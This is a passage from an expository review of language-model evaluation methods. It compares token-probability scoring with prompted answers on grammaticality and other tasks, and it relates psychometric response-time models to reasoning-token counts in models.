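High confidence also leaves little detail in the other probabilities. Song and Park tested three instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and on ARC and CommonsenseQA the top letter often had a probability close to 1. They measured how evenly each model spread the remainder over the other three options. For individual questions, this measure barely correlated between models. It therefore can't be treated as a property of the question, such as the quality of its distractors, though it may reflect real differences in how plausible each model rates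 the options. Song and Park use it only to compare whole benchmarks.

### Repeatability and access

Token probabilities can change when an evaluator sends the same prompt again, partly because batch size affects rounding. The same effect changes written outputs at temperature 0. Gu and colleagues suggest that evaluators could count options with very close scores as ties, though OLMES doesn't yet do so. Evaluators can measure the variation by repeating some of the calls.

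Many evaluators can't get the probabilities. In mid-2025, Thelwall and Yang reported that OpenAI's interface for ChatGPT models returned at most the five most probable tokens at each position, and that Gemini returned none. Providers change these limits between models and interfaces, so an evaluator has to check them before designing a test. Song and Park's 2026 study used open-weight models, which give access to every logit because anyone can download and run them.

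A list of the five most likely tokens is often enough for letter scoring, provided all four letters are on it. If D is missing, the evaluator knows only that D is no more likely than the fifth token. Cloze scoring needs the probability of each token in the answer. To score "carbon dioxide", the software has to supply "carbon" itself and then read the probability of "dioxide", even if the model would have written something else. An interface that returns probabilities only for text the model generates doesn't allow this.

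An evaluator without access to token probabilities can still sample repeatedly and count the answers. Sampling takes more compute and can miss rare answers. It also can't measure bits per byte on a long reference solution, because the model would almost never reproduce the solution word for word. For a reasoning model's final answer, though, the evaluator would have to sample even with access to the probabilities.

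## Whether probabilities show knowledge that questions miss

An evaluator who can't get a model's token probabilities can still ask it questions, but some researchers argue that questions miss knowledge that probabilities reveal. Others argue that a probability isn't evidence of knowledge in the ordinary sense. The best-documented case is grammar, where a model can write correct sentences nearly all the time and still answer badly when asked whether a sentence is correct.

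### Competence and performance

In linguistics, competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A tired person may say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" and still know the rule that verbs agree with their subjects.

Linguists disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) cites Roni Katzir's argument that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because more time or resources can't help it recover from a mistake. Reasoning models weaken this argument, since they often correct themselves when they can write more before answering. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to strings of words as its competence and the way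 it responds to prompts as its performance.

Their example starts with the words "The keys to the cabinet". In the direct method, the evaluator gives the model only these words and compares P("are") with P("is") for the next word. A model that has learned agreement should favour "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In the other method, the evaluator uses a metalinguistic prompt, a question about language. The evaluator presents the same words as the start of a sentence, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares P("are") with P("is") after the question.

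The evaluator reads token probabilities in both methods, and the model either continues a sentence or answers a question about the sentence. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both cases. But the question adds work, because the model has to interpret it and apply it to the quoted words.

### Four experiments from 2023

Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks. All but the first used minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ only in the feature being tested.

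| Task | Direct method | Metalinguistic prompt | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of the sentence's real last word | Asks for the next word | 606 sentences |
| Compare two words | "The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or "interview" | Asks which word is more likely | 395 pairs |
| Judge a sentence | Probability of "Every child has studied" and of "Every child have studied" | Asks about each sentence separately | 735 pairs |
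| Compare two sentences | Same as above | Shows both and asks which is better | The same 735 pairs |

The tests covered three of Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Each question had three wordings. The direct method nearly always did at least as well as the questions. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best when the prompt was an instruction.

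Every model that scored above chance did better when the question presented both sentences together than when it presented each one alone. The two methods' results correlated more weakly the less a task resembled next-word prediction.

Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. That conclusion still holds, but the size of the gap they measured is now mostly of historical interest, because the models are small or long obsolete and the prompts contained no solved examples.

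### The exchange over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, drew a much stronger conclusion from asking models questions. They asked three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 (davinci2), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and ChatGPT, whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. They asked each model about every sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers in total.

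The models answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly and said "yes" to 74.7% of them. These figures imply that they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones, so their answers carried a little information about grammar but were strongly biased toward "yes". No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty native speakers did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and much better on the ungrammatical ones.

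The models also changed their answers more often than people did, and Dentella and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models hadn't learned the rules. Some of these changes may come from sampling. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 every time, two successive answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested davinci2 and davinci3 in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. For each sentence, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature, then checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. An invented example is "The prize that the runner who the club had hired won was stolen", which becomes ungrammatical without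 "won". People had also struggled with these sentences, judging only 47.1% correctly.

The probabilities also correlated with people's judgements. The lower a sentence's surprisal was relative to its counterpart, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Among the human participants, 43% accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are ungrammatical according to the key. Some of the participants' apparent errors may therefore reflect differences in how they speak.

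Finally, the researchers gave models the same prompt people had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it wasn't. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues changed the test. People judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to favour one of two. They argue that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found did little better than the models' original answers.

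| Test | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a sentence is correct | 59% | 56% |
| Comparing the probabilities of a minimal pair | At or near 100%, except on centre embedding | At or near 100%, except on centre embedding |
| Sorting single sentences by the best surprisal threshold | 60% | 58% |

Leivada and colleagues also criticise how answers to the C-or-N prompt were scored. One response, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", was counted as a correct C. This is an extraction error, but they don't say how many there were, so it is unclear how much such errors affected the scores. Such errors can't have affected the minimal-pair results, which involved no written answers.

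The remaining dispute is about how to interpret the last two rows of the table. The same probabilities sort the sentences almost perfectly when they are compared in pairs, but barely better than chance when each sentence is judged on its own.

### Why paired and single sentences give different results

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the difference with a theory of how text comes about. A writer has a message *m* and usually expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) but sometimes makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* sums over all the ways it could have arisen:

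P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*)

The sum covers every message and both values of *g*, so a string can be improbable because it contains an error or because people rarely have reason to express its message.

Their example combines "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only three of the eight combinations are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People talk about a single moon more often than about several. GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", which fits the idea that an unusual message can raise surprisal more than a grammatical error does.

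In a minimal pair, both sentences express nearly the same message. If ε is the small probability of making an error, the theory simplifies to:

- log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(*m*)
- log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + a constant

Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error. Two pairs with invented log-probabilities show the effect:

| Pair | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Difference |
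|---|---|---|---|
| "I ate an apple" / "I eated an apple" | −18 | −25 | 7 |
| "Cordelia ate a quince" / "Cordelia eated a quince" | −30 | −37 | 7 |

The grammatical sentence is more probable in both pairs. But "I eated an apple" is more probable than "Cordelia ate a quince", so even the best probability threshold classifies only three of the four sentences correctly.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three main predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs, using GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B for English and two other models for Chinese.

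1. **The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message.** They did, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences were less alike in meaning.
2. **Differences in log-probability within pairs should match differences in people's acceptability ratings.** They correlated in both languages. The correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly so in Chinese.
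3. **Probability may separate unpaired sentences poorly.** The researchers measured separation by the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. It never exceeded 0.75, even with scores adjusted for length or word frequency. On minimal pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time.

These tests don't support the theory equally. A model that knew nothing about grammar could satisfy the first prediction, because near-identical strings tend to have similar probabilities. It could also satisfy the third, because it couldn't separate the sentences at all. The agreement with people's ratings and the accuracy on minimal pairs are better evidence that the models had learned something about grammar.

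The theory does answer the objection about thresholds. Even a model that had learned English grammar perfectly would give some ungrammatical sentences higher probabilities than some grammatical ones, so the 58–60% accuracy doesn't show that davinci2 and davinci3 lacked grammatical knowledge.

The theory may also help explain the poor results on centre embedding. It assumes ε is roughly the same for every message, but Hu, Wilcox and colleagues note that people may make more errors when a sentence has several layers of embedding. If the training text often contains the ungrammatical version, the difference in probability between it and the grammatical one will be smaller.

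### Who supplies the comparison

The theory doesn't answer another objection. In a minimal-pair test, the researcher, not the model, chooses two sentences with the same message, knows which one contains the error, and interprets the lower probability as a sign of ungrammaticality. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) argue in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that probabilities are numbers that people interpret, not linguistic behaviour, and that a lower probability doesn't mean the model recognises a sentence as wrong.

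How serious this is depends on the claim. When a model writes, possible next words compete with each other, as "are" and "is" do after "The keys to the cabinet", so minimal pairs are good evidence about which forms a model will tend to write. They are weaker evidence that it can spot an error in a single sentence, because it would have to do that without seeing the correct version.

The two sides also disagree about how to compare models fairly with people. Leivada and colleagues want both to take the same test, as in any experiment that compares two groups. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that a test should suit the abilities of whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. In their view, asking models about grammar adds a difficulty that people don't face to the same degree.

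Dentella and colleagues see a paradox in calling an ability human-like if models need methods that can't apply to people to show it. Their 2025 study therefore used only questions. It took 40 of the original sentences, covering four phenomena, and compared newer models with the earlier human results. ChatGPT-4, tested in September 2023, answered correctly 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. But its accuracy was 93.5% on grammatical sentences and about 67% on ungrammatical ones, where people did better. It also changed its answer slightly more often than people did, in 12.5% of repetitions compared with 9.6%.

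Each standard is reasonable for a different claim. To show that a model judges sentences as people do, researchers need to give both the same question and score the answers in the same way. A method that works only on models is enough to show that a model has learned the difference between "has studied" and "have studied". The correlations reported by Hu, Mahowald and colleagues show that models' probabilities can predict people's judgements, but not that the models could make the judgements themselves.

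### Difficulties that the test adds

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with children. A child may fail a test because of task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, such as understanding the question. Infants of six to nine months can look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested four abilities, each in two ways, in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

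| Ability | Lower demands | Higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and intuitive answers | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability after the passage | Read its probability after a question about the passage |
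| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is more correct |

The gap between the two versions tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting intuitive answers, and it was mostly flat in the Pythia models. Training had a similar effect. As OLMo 7B trained, its ability to predict words and continue patterns showed up earlier in the low-demand tests.

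Comparing models by asking them questions can therefore exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one. If both have learned a rule but only the large one can handle the question, only the large one will appear to have learned it.

The results for grammar and word prediction support this explanation better than those for digit patterns and intuitive problems. In the latter two, the low-demand version supplies the possible answers. Working an answer out is often part of the ability an evaluator wants to measure, so it would be misleading to dismiss it as an irrelevant demand. For example, one problem says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Preferring $1.50 to the intuitive $3 for the coat is easier than finding $1.50.

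### Whether answers report a model's own probabilities

Linguists ask people about grammar partly because they assume people answer from the same knowledge they use when they speak. A model's answers might likewise reflect its own probabilities, though imperfectly. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

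For each model and minimal pair, the researchers calculated the difference in log-probability between the two sentences. They also measured how strongly the model favoured one sentence when asked about them, using the probabilities of its possible answers. They then checked how well a model's answers predicted its own sentence probabilities and those of other models.

A model's answers could predict its own probabilities simply because similar training gives many models similar preferences. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore included nearly identical models, such as two versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting values. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

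The researchers found no such advantage. On 294 pairs hard enough to produce some disagreement, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its answers predicted similar models' probabilities about as well. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random word sequences, gave the same result.

Nearly all the models did well on grammar by both methods, but each model often failed on different pairs under the two methods. Agreement between the methods, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25. If a model got 90% of pairs right by each method, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that it got about two-thirds of the pairs it failed by one method right by the other.

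Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, while larger models were more accurate when asked questions. So for large models, questions can reveal knowledge that probabilities miss.

Failing to find privileged access doesn't prove that models lack it, and Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger or closed models might show it. But for the models they tested, an answer about grammar is separate evidence from the model's sentence probabilities, not simply a noisy report of them, so an evaluator who has both should report both.

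### When asking gives better results

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found a larger advantage for questions in a case where the right sentence contains something models rarely write. The study tested focus, the way stress on a word affects whether a sentence fits its context. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both sentences are grammatical, so only the context determines which is better.

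Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stressed word in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Each took three tests:

- **String probability.** The better sentence should be more probable in its context.
- **Forced choice.** The model sees both sentences and chooses A or B. The test combines its preferences from both orders.
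- **Yes or no.** The model sees one sentence at a time and says whether it is acceptable.

String probabilities beat chance for all 17 models and were the best method for the smaller ones. But in Qwen3.5 27B and the three larger Gemma 4 models, at least one wording of the forced choice did significantly better, by a wide margin in the Gemma models. Gemma 4 31B had the highest score, 95.3%, under forced choice. Yes-or-no questions generally did worse than forced choice, especially in larger models.

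Pasternak thinks this happens because models seldom add emphasis unless the conversation already contains some. That makes both sentences unlikely as output, so the difference between their probabilities is a noisier guide to which one fits. In a forced choice, the emphasis is already in the input, so the model doesn't have to produce it.

To test this, Pasternak replaced the ordinary markers with random punctuation, such as "$:#swam#:$". If unlikely output was the problem, this change should hurt string probabilities more than forced choice, and it did. Across models and the two wordings, forced choice significantly beat string probabilities in 12 cases, up from 5 with the ordinary markers. String probabilities still beat chance for every model, so the models had learned something about focus that didn't depend on familiar formatting.

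The study covers one phenomenon and uses pairs written by one person. Without the context, larger models still did slightly better than chance, so the sentences contain some cues of their own. But results were much higher with the context, and the drop with random markers fits the explanation well.

Pasternak suggests that string probabilities are closer to a test of production, and questions are closer to a test of comprehension. On this view, a low score on one doesn't mean the other's result is wrong.

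### Looking inside the model

Another approach uses neither string probabilities nor written answers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for grammaticality in models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a sentence. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads those numbers:

1. Run labelled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences through the model and record its representation of each.
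2. Average the representations of each group, giving μ₁ for the grammatical sentences and μ₀ for the others.
3. Subtract to get a direction, θ = μ₁ − μ₀.
4. Classify a new sentence with centred representation *x* as grammatical if θ · *x* is above zero.

The probe has a fixed threshold and needs no matching sentence, so it comes closer to the test that Leivada and colleagues asked for. Li and Kim fitted probes for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested the probes on 67 sets of sentences from another source. A probe counted as successful on a set if its advantage over probes fitted to shuffled labels was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of sets for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

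The probes might have detected probability instead of grammar, since grammatical sentences are usually more probable. Li and Kim therefore fitted some probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would lead to wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Other properties were harder to rule out completely, because probes fitted to grammar sometimes also detected differences such as plausibility, though far less often than they detected other kinds of grammatical error.

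This is good evidence that a single sentence's representation contains information about grammaticality that its probability doesn't capture. But success required only a small improvement over chance, and the probes were generally less accurate on single sentences than probability comparisons were on minimal pairs. The researchers also supplied the labels that defined θ. A probe may find information that the model doesn't use when it writes or answers questions.

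### What a failed question or a probability difference can support

A wrong answer is weak evidence of missing knowledge if a model with the knowledge would often answer wrongly too. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has learned a rule, and that a model without the rule would answer wrongly half the time. If a small model with the rule would still answer wrongly 45% of the time because the question confuses it, one wrong answer lowers the evaluator's estimate from 50% to 47%. If a large model with the rule would answer wrongly 5% of the time, one wrong answer lowers the estimate to 9%.

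An evaluator can estimate this slip rate by asking the same kind of question about sentences that are easy to judge. Dentella and colleagues did this with people in 2023 and excluded 14 who misjudged control sentences such as "Red is new door the". If a model also accepts that sentence, its other answers probably reflect how it handles the question more than whether it knows the rule. A failure is stronger evidence that the model doesn't know the rule when it judges the easy sentences correctly, fails under several wordings and also gives the wrong sentence in a minimal pair a higher probability.

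A small probability difference is weak evidence of usable ability. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.12 after "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "is" 0.08. A minimal-pair test counts this as a success. But at temperature 1, when the model writes one of these two words, it will write "is" 40% of the time. Reporting the size of the difference, as well as which word was more probable, would show this.

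Even a large difference may not carry over to another task. Davinci2 and davinci3 favoured the grammatical sentence in nearly every pair outside centre embedding, but their answers were little better than chance when they were asked to check a sentence. To find out whether a model can proofread, an evaluator should give it single sentences, with and without errors, and score both the errors it catches and the correct sentences it wrongly flags.

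## Response time in people and computation in models

On the atmosphere item, a student who picks nitrogen after 2.4 seconds gets the same mark as one who picks it after 40 seconds, though the first seems to know the fact better. Computer-based tests log these response times automatically. Language models have no exact equivalent, and the closest is the amount of computation used to produce an answer.

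### Speed and ability as separate quantities

The most popular model of response times comes from the psychometrician Wim van der Linden. Jo and Wilson give its equation for time as

log *T* = τ − φζ + ε

*T* is the time a person takes on an item, τ is the item's time demand, and ζ is the person's speed. φ is the item's sensitivity, or how much a difference in speed affects the time taken, and ε is random noise. Because the equation uses the logarithm, a fast person saves a fraction of the time on each item rather than a fixed number of seconds.

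Suppose someone of average speed (ζ = 0) typically takes 10 seconds on an item with a φ of 1. A person with a speed of 0.5 typically takes 10 × e^(−0.5), or 6.1 seconds, and a person with a speed of −0.5 takes 16.5 seconds. On an item with the same time demand but a φ of 0.2, these two people typically take 9.0 and 11.1 seconds.

Ability doesn't appear in this equation. A second equation, usually from item response theory, uses ability and item difficulty to predict whether an answer is right. *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models* describes the assumption that allows the equations to be separate, which is that speed doesn't help to predict who will answer correctly among people of equal ability, and ability doesn't help to predict who will finish first among people of equal speed.

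When speed and ability are correlated across a group, response times make estimates of ability more precise, as De Boeck and Jeon explain in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (2019). If the faster students in a group are usually the more able ones, a student with a middling score and quick times is probably a little more able than the score suggests.

The model also assumes that each person works at the same speed throughout the test. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* notes that this assumption tends to suit tests with generous time limits or none. People speed up when they are running out of time, and some switch between quick and slow answers for other reasons. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* extends the model to allow for a quick state and a slow one.

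### Trading speed for accuracy

People can usually answer more accurately by slowing down. Van der Linden calls the measured speed and ability "effective" because they depend on how each test-taker balances speed against accuracy, which the tester doesn't know.

Suppose Gita gets 90% of questions right at 12 seconds each and 75% at 6 seconds, while Hugo gets 80% and 60% at the same speeds. Gita is better at either pace, but if she hurries and Hugo doesn't, he scores 80% and she scores 75%. Recording their times would at least show that they worked at different paces.

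People who know a subject well are often both quicker and more accurate than others, so response times for a group don't show whether any one person would gain by taking longer. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, people chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Those who took longer did better than chance when the rule was realistic, but not when it was arbitrary. The extra time may have helped them on the realistic rules, or the people who took longer may have been more careful.

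Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found two opposing relations between response time and accuracy in data from H-ARC, a task in which people work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. Across puzzles, easier ones took less time and were solved more often. The two relations nearly cancel, so comparing all right and wrong attempts shows almost no difference in time.

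The failed attempts also differed in effort, with people typically making 16 edits to the grid in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Many of the short failures look like people giving up early, while the long ones involved real work. A short time could therefore mean fluency, a guess or giving up, so the tester also needs the answers to tell these apart. Someone who is quick and nearly always right is probably fluent, and someone who is quick but right about as often as chance is probably guessing.

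### Finding rapid guesses

Guessing is most common when a test has no consequences for the people who take it. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, report that rapid guesses made up from under 1% to nearly 20% of responses in large educational surveys. The usual remedy is to set a time threshold for each item and treat any faster response as a guess, because nobody could have read and considered the question in that time.

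In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong turned this into a measure of effort:

response-time effort = items answered at or above the threshold / all items

If a student answers 8 of 40 items in less than the threshold time, the effort score is 32/40, or 0.80. Under a common rule, people count as engaged only if their effort score is above 0.90, so this student would count as disengaged. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, students with lower effort scores tend to do worse on the test.

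Whether a fast answer counts as a guess depends on the threshold. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* (Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne, 2022) sets it at 10% of the average time for the item, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. If the atmosphere item takes people 8 seconds on average, the threshold is 0.8 seconds and an answer after 2.4 seconds counts as a real attempt. A fixed threshold of 3 seconds for every item would make the same answer a guess. The 10% rule rarely flags a real attempt, but it misses some guesses.

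The tester then has to decide how to score the flagged guesses. Suppose the student in the example gets 24 of the 32 other items right, and 2 of the 8 guesses right by luck. The ordinary score is 26/40, or 65%. Effort-moderated scoring treats rapid guesses as missing, which gives 24/32, or 75%.

The 75% is a fair estimate only if the student guessed on a random selection of items, but people guess more on hard ones. If the student would have got only 3 of the 8 guessed items right by trying, the best estimate is 27/40, or 67.5%, which is closer to the ordinary score than to the corrected one.

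Removing rapid guesses can also change comparisons between groups. Welling and colleagues describe a study of PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in which boys guessed rapidly more often than girls of the same ability. Correcting for this shifted the gender gap in favour of boys by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.40 in science. The corrected gap estimates how boys and girls would compare if everyone tried, rather than how they actually did on a test that had no consequences for them.

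In simulations, Welling and colleagues got the best group comparisons by treating individual rapid guesses as missing. Adjusting only for each person's effort score was not enough. An effort score of 0.80 is therefore a useful warning about a student, but it doesn't identify which answers to discount.

Rapid guesses also distort estimates of speed, because they make people look faster than they are. Deribo and colleagues analysed a computer-skills test that 624 German university students took under supervision and 4,906 took without supervision. Different ways of handling the guesses led to different conclusions about how speed relates to ability and very different estimates of how much precision the response times added.

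### Why seconds mislead for models

Seconds are a poor measure for a language model. Jo and Wilson point out that hardware, batching and network delays, which have little to do with ability, often account for most of a model's response time. A 1,000-token response takes 20 seconds on a server that produces 50 tokens a second and 5 seconds on one that produces 200.

Response time can still give some information when comparing answers from the same system. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six systems on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, took 0.2 seconds either way.

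The difference between these two results probably comes from the length of the responses. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) notes that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens. Response time therefore varies little when a model writes a short answer to every question, but it can vary much more when a reasoning model writes far more on one question than on another. Evaluators can avoid the noise from servers and networks by counting reasoning tokens instead of timing responses.

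Token counts are less comparable between models than within one, because models split text differently and a large model does more arithmetic for each token than a small one. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. The sociologist Thomas Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, lists the average reasoning length of several models on the same task, which makes a comparison possible.

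| Model | Parameters used per token | Average reasoning tokens | Rough number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL 16B | 3 billion | 414 | 2.5 trillion |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.8 billion | 781 | 5.9 trillion |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 2,101 | 37.8 trillion |

Qwen wrote 2.7 times as many tokens as Gemma but did about 6.4 times as much arithmetic while reasoning. The amount of arithmetic can't be estimated the same way for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, because their developers don't disclose the number of parameters. Token counts can also be coarse, since OpenAI reports o3's in blocks of 64.

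### Reasoning length as a spending policy

Jo and Wilson adapt van der Linden's equation to models:

log *T* = τ + φζ + β·*Z* + ε

*T* is now a measure of computation, such as reasoning tokens, operations or seconds. *Z* stands for outside influences such as hardware, server load and decoding settings, and β for the size of their effects. ζ changes from speed to "deliberation propensity", meaning how much computation a model tends to use across tasks. It has a positive sign in the equation because a higher propensity leads to more computation.

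In their view, *T* reflects choices about design and spending, which depend on prompts, system policies and limited resources. It doesn't reveal a cognitive process the way a person's response time may.

For example, *Exstill* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek raised the effort setting of its V4.1-Flash model from 25 to 100, answers to problems from the 2026 AIME grew from about 4,600 tokens to 11,400. The model's parameters were the same at both settings, so the answers can't have grown because the model had learned or forgotten anything.

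Prompts can have a similar effect. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run on tasks with a default option as on tasks without one, possibly because the model spent tokens on evaluating the default. Evaluators comparing two models' reasoning lengths should therefore hold the prompt and the effort setting constant. Even then, a longer average may only mean that a developer trained the model to write more.

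### Whether models reason longer where people take longer

Comparing a model's token counts between items cancels out any general tendency to write more. The comparison then tests whether the model uses more tokens on the items that people find hard.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared people's response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements and grid puzzles like those in H-ARC. According to Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the study found that the correlation between tokens and response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 between the averages for whole tasks.

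The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, and tasks as different as small sums and grid puzzles would probably rank in a similar order on almost any measure of work. The within-task figure is the better test because it measures whether a model distinguishes harder syllogisms from easier ones.

Question length can also create a correlation by itself, since a longer question takes people longer to read and may lead a model to write more. Henry Arthur's *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* controls for length. In the experiment, 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the likelier of two explanations for what happened in between. Item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times.

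After Arthur removed the part of both measures that length could predict, correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had the highest correlation, reasoning length accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in people's times. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20.

Those figures come from one greedy response per item, which is a noisy measure. When Arthur sampled GPT-OSS-20B 25 times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the token counts, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The estimate stabilized after 19 runs for that model, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

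Davidson extended the comparison to a task with no correct answer. 1,854 US adults each saw 15 pairs of made-up social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts varied in topic, author, replies, likes, and which slur they contained, if any.

Davidson expected a pair of posts to be hard when both contained the same slur, because this removed the most obvious difference between them. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. Because Davidson made the pairs harder by design, these results are stronger evidence that both people and models respond to difficulty than a correlation would be.

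For single decisions, the correlations between people's response times and the models' reasoning tokens were only 0.15 to 0.19, so token counts explained roughly 3% of the variation in people's times. When Davidson averaged all the pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size left them at 0.14 to 0.19, so the rise did not come from averaging alone. Reasoning length therefore predicts which kinds of decision people find slow far better than it predicts how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

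### Objections to the comparison

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that a correlation doesn't show the models need the extra tokens. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, including a condition with no reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also used similar numbers of tokens to add one-digit and two-digit numbers, while people took longer to add the two-digit ones.

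They suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a case where a learned pattern of this kind seems to have failed. DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more reasoning tokens to square a number than to calculate a sum and square it, even though it was less accurate on the two-step task.

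The accuracy result shows that a count of reasoning tokens doesn't measure how much computation a problem requires. But the result may depend on the tasks being easy. A model that already does arithmetic almost perfectly has little room to improve by reasoning more. On the harder benchmarks in *Exstill*, DeepSeek's higher effort setting raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 76.3%.

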